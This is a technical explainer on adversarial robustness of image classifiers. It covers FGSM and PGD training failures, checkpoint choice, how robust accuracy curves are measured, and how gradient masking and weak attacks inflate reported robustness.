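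Plain FGSM training still shows the problem in work from 2025 and 2026. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in about 250 categories, and its accuracy against ten-step PGD ended near zero. They also fine-tuned (continued training on new data) transformers, a newer network design, that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. This fine-tuning was stable with FGSM at 4/255 and 8/255, even from a zero start. Collapse began at 12/255 when they updated all the parameters, but it didn't occur even at 32/255 when they updated only the final layer. At 8/255, FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter of the time of PGD fine-tuning, and robust accuracy for Swin, one of the transformers, was 1.39 points lower on average than with PGD.

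Several remedies also work when training from scratch. *SORA* (2026) lists randomization and adaptive step sizes among the main approaches. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten fast methods, including its own, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None collapsed within 110 epochs, and each method's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell by less than one point between its best and final checkpoints. Larger budgets can still cause collapse. Zhao and colleagues sorted each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class and raised the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they did this for the high-confidence images, but doing it for the low-confidence images, most of which the network was already misclassifying, could trigger a collapse.

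Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a model output a particular class. In their account, the network starts to predict the class from the adversarial perturbation instead of from the picture. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops the same idea. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights.

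### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD avoids the sudden collapse, but robust accuracy can still fall. Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD for both training and testing. They cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images reached a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Clean error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

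They found that robust accuracy declined in every setting they tried. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates for PGD training. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget was 128/255, except on ImageNet, for which the paper gives conflicting values.

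| Images and norm | Clean, best → final | Robust, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 89.8% → 90.0% | 61.0% → 54.4% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 92.8% → 93.0% | 74.8% → 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 86.1% → 86.6% | 56.8% → 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.7% → 89.0% | 71.6% → 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 52.7% → 54.1% | 28.1% → 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 62.5% → 60.1% | 43.2% → 37.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 63.0% → 49.5% | 37.3% → 14.5% |
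| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 59.9% → 36.8% | 37.0% → 5.2% |

In the last three rows, clean accuracy fell along with robust accuracy. On ImageNet it fell by 13.5 points under ℓ∞ and 23.1 under ℓ2, enough for anyone monitoring it to notice a problem. Rice and colleagues produced these two runs by continuing to train models that other researchers had released, and the results fluctuated a great deal. The standard deviation of clean accuracy over the last five epochs of the ℓ∞ run was 14 points. The drop was less noticeable on CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, where clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points and robust accuracy by 5.7. Clean accuracy also fell with TRADES under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% to 66.1%, while robust accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.8%.

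In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails to generalize from a weak attack to a stronger one, so running PGD on the training images is enough to detect it. In robust overfitting, the network fails to generalize from training images to new ones under the same attack, so the quick check that Wong and colleagues use on training images would miss it. Running PGD on images kept out of training detects both. A run can also avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step to 7/255, the catastrophic collapse disappeared, but robust accuracy still declined from 46.3% to 40.2% while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.6%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both kinds of overfitting occur because the network forgets features that several classes share.

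### Choosing a checkpoint

In the CIFAR-10 run under ℓ∞, the final checkpoint's clean accuracy is 0.5 points higher than the best checkpoint's, but its robust accuracy is 8.2 points lower. Choosing between them by clean accuracy would therefore select the less robust one. Rice and colleagues report twelve such pairs, counting their runs with FGSM and TRADES. In eight of them, the checkpoint with higher clean accuracy is less robust. Across these eight, its clean accuracy is 0.7 points higher on average and its robust accuracy is 4.9 points lower. In the other four pairs, the checkpoint with higher clean accuracy is also more robust. The comparison covers only two checkpoints per run, and another checkpoint may have the highest clean accuracy overall.

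Choosing a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set is a problem because the same data is then used to select the model and to evaluate it. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under attack on those images. With a PreAct ResNet-18, this checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. A small validation set was enough to recover nearly all of the lost robust accuracy.

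The choice of checkpoint can also distort comparisons between training methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure depended on early stopping, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when training ran to the end. With the same network design and test attack, ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% when they used its best checkpoint too. They concluded that PGD training with early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer methods had claimed over it by 2020.

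Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or masking parts of the training images, did no better than early stopping. The exception was adding unlabelled images to the training set, with labels assigned by another classifier. Combined with early stopping, this raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

The choice of checkpoint still matters with newer training methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues tested FGSM-SDI, a fast method that learns where the attack should start. Between its best and final checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 43.71% to 45.40%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 15.43% to 12.47%. With MART, a slower method that uses ten attack steps, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, while accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 20.93% to 12.36%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a method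 whose best and final checkpoints perform similarly on CIFAR-10. Its best checkpoint is only about as good as those of older methods, so its main advantage is that the trainer doesn't have to stop at the right moment.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025), for example, still uses performance on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. The attack on those images should match the robustness that the trainer wants. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) studies networks that must resist attacks under several norms at once, trained with Muon, a recent rule for updating parameters. Muon made robust accuracy rise faster early in training, but several runs still lost much of it by the end. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy under the combined attacks. It warns against choosing by clean accuracy or by accuracy under a single norm,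 and against simply taking the final epoch.

### Fine-tuning with level clean accuracy

Clean accuracy can also hide an improvement in robustness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP. This model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and classifies the image by finding the label whose text has the most similar embedding. The perturbation was JPEG compression, an ordinary change that no attacker had optimized. One part of the training loss penalized differences between the embeddings of an image and its compressed copy, and the other penalized departures from the original model's embeddings of uncompressed images.

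Robustness was measured by how far an image's embeddings spread across compression levels, with 0 meaning that the embeddings are identical. After fine-tuning on 20,000 ImageNet images, the average spread fell from 0.084 to 0.06, while clean accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 68.38% to 67.99%. Without the second part of the loss, the spread fell to 0.01, but clean accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. Judged by spread alone, this useless model would have ranked as the most robust.

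Spread and robust accuracy are different measures, and resistance to JPEG compression is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on perturbed images falls roughly in line with the spread, so the fine-tuned model probably classifies compressed images better than the original did, although they don't report its accuracy on them. Compression had lowered the original model's average accuracy only from 68.4% to 65.1%, so there was little room for improvement.

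Different ways of fine-tuning the same model can give similar clean accuracy and quite different robustness. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a robustly pre-trained vision transformer (ViT) on photographs of flowers, using PGD at 8/255, and tested it with ten steps of PGD. Updating only the final layer gave 80.24% clean and 37.03% robust accuracy. Updating the bias terms as well, the constants a network adds inside its layers, gave 80.91% and 46.14%, and updating every parameter gave 81.61% and 49.83%. Fine-tuning against adversarial perturbations usually does change clean accuracy, however. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies models such as CLIP that link images and text, reports a significant loss of clean accuracy.

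With Swin on the same photographs, updating every parameter gave slightly lower clean accuracy than updating only the final layer (80.06% against 80.66%) but higher robust accuracy (48.43% against 41.63%). On photographs of dog breeds, however, updating only the final layer gave both higher clean accuracy (88.02% against 65.28%) and higher robust accuracy (34.15% against 24.48%).

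## How a robust accuracy curve is measured

Most of the comparisons so far use robust accuracy at a single budget. To get it at every budget, an evaluator has to measure each test image's distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it (0 if the model already gets it wrong). Let F(ε) be the share of test images whose distance is at most ε, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of the distances. The robust accuracy curve is one minus that share:

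R(ε) = 1 − F(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{dᵢ > ε}

where dᵢ is the distance of image i.

### An example with ten images

Two models, A and B, each misclassify one of ten test images. In units of 1/255, the ten ℓ∞ distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 9, 10 and 12 for model A, and 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 for model B. Each model's curve plots the fraction of its distances that exceed each budget.

| Budget ε (1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
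|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models have 90% clean accuracy. At ε = 2 model B leads by 90% to 50%, and at ε = 8 model A leads by 30% to 0%. Tiny changes make A misclassify most of its images, but three require much larger changes, while B misclassifies all of its images once the changes reach a moderate size. Someone who tested at only one of these budgets would not see that the ranking reverses, which also happens with some real models.

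A change of exactly 2 fits a budget of 2, so the table counts it as a successful attack. Cinà and colleagues use the same rule, but Dong and colleagues describe counting only changes smaller than ε, which would give model A 70% at ε = 2. The difference rarely matters for distances with many decimal places. Under ℓ0, every distance is a whole number, so the choice shifts the entire curve sideways by one.

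### Origin of the practice

Researchers drew such curves for spam filters and malware detectors before deep networks. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) proposed simulating attacks while a classifier is being designed and measuring how far its performance falls, with examples from three real applications. According to a related chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier evaluations had each been tied to one application, so researchers in a new field often had to start again and could hardly compare their results with older ones.

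In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied the framework to malware hidden in PDF files. Their attack follows the classifier's gradient and, much like PGD, projects back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it moves further than a maximum distance from the original file. They raised this maximum to simulate "increasingly pessimistic attack scenarios". They meant the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer has to change.

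*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, calls the resulting plot a security evaluation curve. Its horizontal axis can show any capability of the attacker, including how many corrupted examples they add to the training data.

In 2019 several groups applied the idea to adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget as one of the most useful checks on an evaluation. Göpfert and colleagues named the plot a "robustness curve" and argued that any single ε is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Their curve shows the error rate, 1 − R(ε) in the notation above, so it starts at the clean error rate and rises. They computed it for simple classifiers with known distances and left estimating it for deep networks to future work. Dong and colleagues then estimated accuracy curves for 16 image classifiers under 15 attacks. They also plotted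 accuracy against attack effort, counted in iterations or queries. This second plot can distinguish a model that an attack breaks in 10 iterations from one that takes 100, even if both end at zero accuracy.

### Repeating a fixed-budget attack on a grid

All the ways of measuring the curve begin alike:

1. Fix the test images, the norm, the pixel scale and the attacker's goal.
2. Classify the unmodified images, and give each misclassified one a distance of 0.
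3. Search for a small change that breaks each remaining image, and record its size. If the search finds none, record the distance as infinite.
4. If several attacks are in use, keep the smallest distance that any of them found for each image.
5. Plot the share of distances above ε.

Step 4 has to be done image by image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 3 and 9 for two images, and another finds 8 and 4 for the same two images. At ε = 5, each attack alone fools the model on only one image, but together they fool it on both.

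The methods differ in step 3. The simplest is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at each of several chosen budgets. In the ten-image example, testing every whole-number budget from 1 to 12 takes 108 attack runs per model, 12 for each of the nine images the model classifies correctly before any attack. An image that breaks at one budget also counts as broken at every larger one, so the evaluator can work upward and skip the remaining runs for that image. This cuts the total to 43 runs for model A and 54 for model B.

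Robust models take more queries to test, because more images stay correctly classified and go through the whole attack. At a single ℓ2 budget, Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack needed 195 queries against a CIFAR-10 model with zero robust accuracy and 7,566 against one with 77.1%. To draw whole curves, they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Nine of the ten budgets were percentiles of distances that other attacks had already found, which placed the points where the curve was falling. An evaluator who starts with a grid doesn't have those distances to guide the choice of budgets.

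### Searching for each image's own budget

A binary search tests each image at its own sequence of budgets instead of on a common grid. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 100 for ℓ0. If the attack fails they double the budget, and if it succeeds they halve it, until they have one budget at which it fails and one at which it succeeds. They then keep narrowing the gap between the two by testing the midpoint, for ten attack runs in total.

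Suppose an image has a true distance of 5.3/255 and the attack succeeds at every budget at or above that distance. In units of 1/255, the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The search then tries midpoints: 6 (success), 5 (failure), 5.5 (success), 5.25 (failure), 5.375 (success) and 5.3125 (success). These ten runs place the distance between 5.25 and 5.3125. Each further run halves that interval, whereas halving the spacing of a grid doubles the number of budgets to test. In the ten-image example, where only whole numbers up to 12 matter, four runs per image are enough, or 36 for each model.

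Binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one, an assumption a grid doesn't need. After the attack fails at 4, the search never tries a smaller budget, so if a run at 3 would have found an adversarial example, the recorded distance is too large. FGSM is especially prone to this because its single step can jump over a region of errors, as it did on the collapsed networks of the previous section. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues describe a line search for FGSM before the binary search. For an iterative attack related to PGD, they used binary search alone, with 20 iterations at each budget and a step of 0.15ε. Because the step scales with the budget, the attack can reach the edge of the permitted region in seven steps at any budget.

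The runs also share the computation. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per image, so ten runs get about 200 each, or 100 iterations. They found that one software library started an attack from five random points by default, while other versions of the attack started from one. The extra starts used up the queries before the search reached small budgets. Under ℓ1, the attack's score fell from 90.9% to about 26%, where 100% means matching the smallest distances that any tested attack found. Only one of the six public libraries they tested lets a fixed-budget attack use a separate budget for each image.

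### How a minimum-norm attack adapts its radius

A minimum-norm attack finds a distance in one run, so the ten-image example takes nine runs per model. Carlini and Wagner's older attack uses a weight to balance the size of the change against misclassification, and it has to repeat its optimization to find a good weight for each image. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack called FMN, which avoids repeating the optimization by running something close to PGD and changing the permitted radius as it runs.

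FMN uses a loss L equal to the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. L is negative exactly when the model is wrong. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute L and its gradient at the current image.
2. If the attack hasn't yet found an adversarial example, set the radius to ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q. This treats the model as linear and estimates how far away the boundary is. For ℓ∞ the second norm is ℓ1, as in the distance formula for linear classifiers.
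3. If the attack succeeded earlier but the model now classifies the image correctly, enlarge the radius by a fraction γ.
4. If the model is wrong, save the change if it is the smallest so far. Then shrink the radius by the fraction γ, or to the size of the smallest saved change if that is less.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers L, project the result into the new radius and clip it to valid pixel values.

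Suppose again that the true distance is 5.3/255, and that the attack succeeds whenever its radius allows and has just succeeded at a radius of 6. With γ = 0.10 the radius shrinks to 5.40, which still works. With γ = 0.08 it shrinks to 4.97, which fails. The radius then grows by 6% to 5.27, which just fails, and by 4% to 5.48, which works but is larger than 5.40. Shrinking it by 3% gives 5.31, the smallest successful radius so far. Because γ and the step size both shrink during the run, the radius swings less and less around the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps are unconstrained.

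FMN came within 10% of its final median distance after 14 to 22 forward passes on three robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. The slowest case, an MNIST model under ℓ1, took 631 passes. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries, so their limit of 1,000 queries is about 2,000 by Cinà and colleagues' count.

Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD inside AutoAttack. Their APGDmin shrinks the radius after a success and expands it otherwise, and scales the step size with the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

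Other minimum-norm attacks approach the boundary from the far side. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from a different image that the model puts in another class. It runs a binary search of up to ten steps along the line between the two images to find the boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original image.

With any attack, the evaluator should keep the best change found during the run. Many implementations return the last one instead, so Cinà and colleagues had to record the best one separately.

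### What the ways cost in practice

Cinà and colleagues tested APGD with the budget search alongside minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and PDPGD. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, using the same score as before.

| Norm | Attack | Method | Score | Queries | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | APGD | Budget search | 92.9% | 1,530 | 709 s |
| ℓ2 | DDN | Minimum-norm | 92.9% | 1,996 | 278 s |
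| ℓ2 | FMN | Minimum-norm | 90.8% | 1,996 | 275 s |
| ℓ∞ | APGD | Budget search | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 s |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | Minimum-norm | 90.8% | 1,984 | 285 s |

APGD with the search took about two and a half times as long as FMN, but under ℓ∞ it found clearly smaller distances. Part of the extra time comes from the software. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, another implementation of APGD with the search took 334 seconds, compared with 335 for FMN.

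A minimum-norm attack can also measure robust accuracy at a single budget as well as a fixed-budget attack does. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, using one budget in each of three norms and the same number of queries. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons, by 4 to 9 points, and tied in the sixth. AutoAttack is a harder standard than PGD. Scionis and colleagues tested combinations of minimum-norm attacks on 13 held-out models, with 12,000 queries per image. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, the combinations gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average. Under ℓ∞ they were 0.2 points higher, so AutoAttack succeeded on slightly more images.

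A sensible default for measuring a whole curve is to run one minimum-norm attack per image, then check the most important budgets with a fixed-budget attack. If only a fixed-budget attack is available, a binary search over budgets gives finer distances than a grid for the same number of runs, but a grid is safer when the attack is erratic.

### Choices that change the picture

A coarse grid of budgets can hide a point where two models' curves cross. For example, models A and B might be tested only at 0, 8/255 and 16/255, with A scoring 90%, 30% and 0% and B scoring 90%, 0% and 0%. Straight lines between these points put A ahead at every budget in between. At 2/255 the lines give 75% for A and 67.5% for B, but the true values could be 50% and 90%, which would put B ahead. The measurements show only that each curve lies between its values at neighbouring grid points. A plot that stays level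 until the next tested budget and then drops remains an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a sloping line can fall below the true value.

Where the axis ends also matters, because a plot that stops at 6/255 shows model B level with A or ahead of it throughout. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the axis until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails there isn't working properly. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of the boundary attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1 with no limit on perturbation size, so a curve drawn from it would level off at 62%.

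The largest perturbations on the curve are mainly useful for checking the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, so it is no longer fair to test a model against the original labels. They also note that on MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claimed median distance to an adversarial example can't be right if it is above that.

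Each curve also belongs to one norm. Switching norms only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve, but with a curved boundary it can change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 curve falls from full accuracy to zero in one drop, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves of the same points come down in several steps. For images with n values, the only general relation between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves is

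R∞(ε) ≤ R₂(ε) ≤ R∞(ε/√n)

For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so even a complete ℓ∞ curve only loosely bounds robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy at that budget is at most the ℓ∞ value at 2.3/255 and at least the ℓ∞ value at 0.5, but this lower bound is close to useless.

Mistakes in pixel scaling can produce a curve that is mistaken for a real result. If the software uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and the evaluator enters a budget of 8 instead of 8/255, the attacker may replace the whole image, and accuracy collapses at the first point. If the software uses values from 0 to 255 and the evaluator enters 8/255, the attacker can barely change the image, and the curve stays near clean accuracy. Published distances also use different units. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Brendel and colleagues give a median ℓ1 distance of 0.00116, while Pintor and colleagues,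 using the same attack, give 3.75. The first figure is apparently an average over the 3,072 values in an image, since multiplying it by 3,072 gives 3.56, which is close to the second figure.

A plot of attack success rate can also look different depending on the denominator. At ε = 2, the attack has broken four of the nine images that model A first got right. The success rate is then 44% under Dong and colleagues' convention and 50% under Cinà and colleagues' convention. Under the first convention, the success rate equals 1 − R(ε)/R(0), so every curve starts at zero, whatever the clean accuracy.

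Measuring attack success only over the images a model classifies correctly can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model has 60% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and another has 90% and 54%. The attack succeeds on 25% of the first model's correctly classified images and 40% of the second's, so the first looks more robust although it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. Dong and colleagues change the denominator with the attacker's goal, dividing by all the test images for targeted attacks. Göpfert and colleagues define another curve that starts at zero, the margin curve, which ignores the correct labels and counts every input for which a change within ε can alter the model's answer.

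### When a measured curve rises

True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, but a measured curve can if the evaluator runs a separate attack at each budget. A rise means that the attack missed at least one adversarial example at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack is probably flawed if its success rate falls as the budget grows. The cause may be a step size that suits one budget but not another, or a single long step that passes over nearby errors.

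If measured robust accuracy rises with the attack budget, the evaluator can correct the curve by counting every image broken at one budget as broken at all larger budgets. Suppose an attack on ten images breaks images 1 to 5 at a budget of 4/255, and images 1, 2, 3 and 6 at 6/255. Measured robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But the changes that broke images 4 and 5 are still allowed at 6/255, so six images can be broken at that budget and robust accuracy is at most 40%. Replacing the 60% with the lowest value so far would give 50%, because it would miss the new success on image 6. The evaluator therefore needs to save the result for every image, not just the totals.

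The repair doesn't strengthen the attack. If the attack missed two examples that it had already found at a smaller budget, it has probably missed others that it never found at any budget. The evaluator should look at the raw results before carrying anything forward, because a rise in accuracy is a sign of a weak attack and the corrected curve can't show one. Curves from minimum-norm attacks can't rise either, because the evaluator draws them from a single list of distances. A smooth downward slope is therefore no evidence that the search was thorough.

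## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

A measured robust accuracy curve depends on the attack as well as the model. Write dᵢ for the true distance of image i and d̂ᵢ for the distance an attack found. Because d̂ᵢ is never smaller than dᵢ, the measured curve R̂ never lies below the true curve R:

R̂(ε) − R(ε) = share of images with dᵢ ≤ ε < d̂ᵢ

The measured robust accuracy, R̂, can include images that the model would misclassify under some allowed change that the attack didn't find. The evaluator sees only R̂, so a measured 60% at 8/255 could come from a model that withstands every allowed change on 60% of the images, or from a model with no robustness at all and an attack that fails on 60% of them.

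Anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring the change to the input and running the model on it, but a failed search for one leaves nothing to check. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it would mean showing that no attack works, which an evaluator can't do by running attacks, however many they try.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them, can happen just because of the scale of a model's outputs. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the correct class y, and its gradient is

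∇L = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ·∇zᵢ over the wrong classes i

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 2. Then p_y is 0.88, and the two terms have weights of −0.12 and 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the difference to 200 but changes none of the model's answers, so true robust accuracy stays the same. The wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so both weights become zero and PGD stops changing the input.

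Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. The model had 81.30% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against a version of PGD that used cross-entropy, but 41.16% against the same method with a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores.

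Other defences are built in a way that masks gradients, whether or not their developers intend it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types of these "obfuscated gradients". Gradients are shattered when a defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. They are stochastic when the defence randomizes the network or its input. They explode or vanish when, for example, a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which identified the three types, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

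### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

A more recent case is "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that needs no adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to them. It then classifies from several layers of the network, not just the last. A rule called CrossMax rescales the layers' scores against each other and takes the third-highest for each class.

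There were good reasons to believe it was robust. Its reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was high but not implausible. An attack with no budget limit that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" also produced something that looked like a cat. Researchers had previously seen this in models that really were robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the official code and attacked it on 100 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They averaged ten runs because the model's predictions are partly random. The PGD row shows a separate attack from AutoAttack, and each of the three rows below it adds to the attack in the row above.

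| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second tailored attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the transfer step. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting images on the original model. These images should have failed if CrossMax had provided real robustness, but it had mostly been hiding the gradient. None of the techniques was new, and the final 10.9% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

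Two existing tests would have given a warning that the attack was weak. Plotting the loss around an image showed a surface so spiky that plain gradient steps were unlikely to find an adversarial example. The other test, which Zimmerman and others had proposed, is a unit test for attacks. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should always succeed, but the one in the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases.

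The first version of the rebuttal also had an error, which Fort found. Its attack ran in stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages a change could be as large as k × 8/255. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within its budget, and this one made changes up to ten times too large. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate script.

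### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist of common flaws in evaluations. Several items compare two attack results when it is known in advance which should be higher. If the order is reversed, the attack is faulty, and this check works even when the model's true robustness is unknown.

**Larger budgets.** Accuracy must fall as the budget grows and reach zero when the budget is unlimited, but a model can pass this check and still mask its gradients at small budgets. Attacks on ensemble everything everywhere worked well over long distances, as the cat-like pictures showed, but the spikes near each image still stopped them at 8/255.

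An iterative attack such as PGD should break more images than a single-step attack such as FGSM, since it can do everything the single step does and then continue. If FGSM breaks more, the PGD attack probably has an error or too large a step. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on one image over the iterations. The loss should improve at nearly every step, and if it fluctuates, a smaller step may help. The collapsed networks from FGSM training pass the comparison with FGSM because PGD does break them, so they look robust only to an evaluator who never runs PGD.

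Doubling the number of iterations should change the result very little. If accuracy drops further, the attack hadn't converged. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and Carlini and colleagues cite one defence that took a million iterations of gradient descent to attack. A stable result can still come from an attack that is too weak. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations at a lower loss than a better attack reaches.

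**Attacks without gradients.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also use the gradient, so if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. Dong and colleagues tested ADP, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions, at 8/255. An iterative gradient attack close to PGD reduced its accuracy to 12.2%, while a gradient-free attack called NATTACK reduced it to 2.4%. On the adversarially trained TRADES model, the figures were 56.8% and 55.8%. NATTACK was allowed up to 20,000 queries, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of gradient masking, but a ten-point lead needs an explanation.

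Averages can hide a weak gradient attack, so Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for individual images on which the gradient-free attack succeeds and the gradient attack fails. There should be very few. They also expect transfer attacks and random noise to do worse than white-box attacks. Ensemble everything everywhere failed the transfer comparison, since adversarial images made on the simplified model fooled the full model more often than images made on the full model.

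However, even if a gradient-free attack does worse than a gradient attack, the model may not be robust, because randomness in its outputs also makes gradient-free attacks less effective. On a randomized defence called RSE, Dong and colleagues' gradient attack left 23.5% accuracy, while NES, which estimates the gradient from queries, left 79.7%.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy all of them. Each item was included because it would have exposed a flaw in some earlier evaluation, so the list can miss new kinds of flaw. The evaluator's main task is to work out why existing attacks might fail on this particular model and build one that succeeds, as Zhang and colleagues did by removing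 CrossMax.

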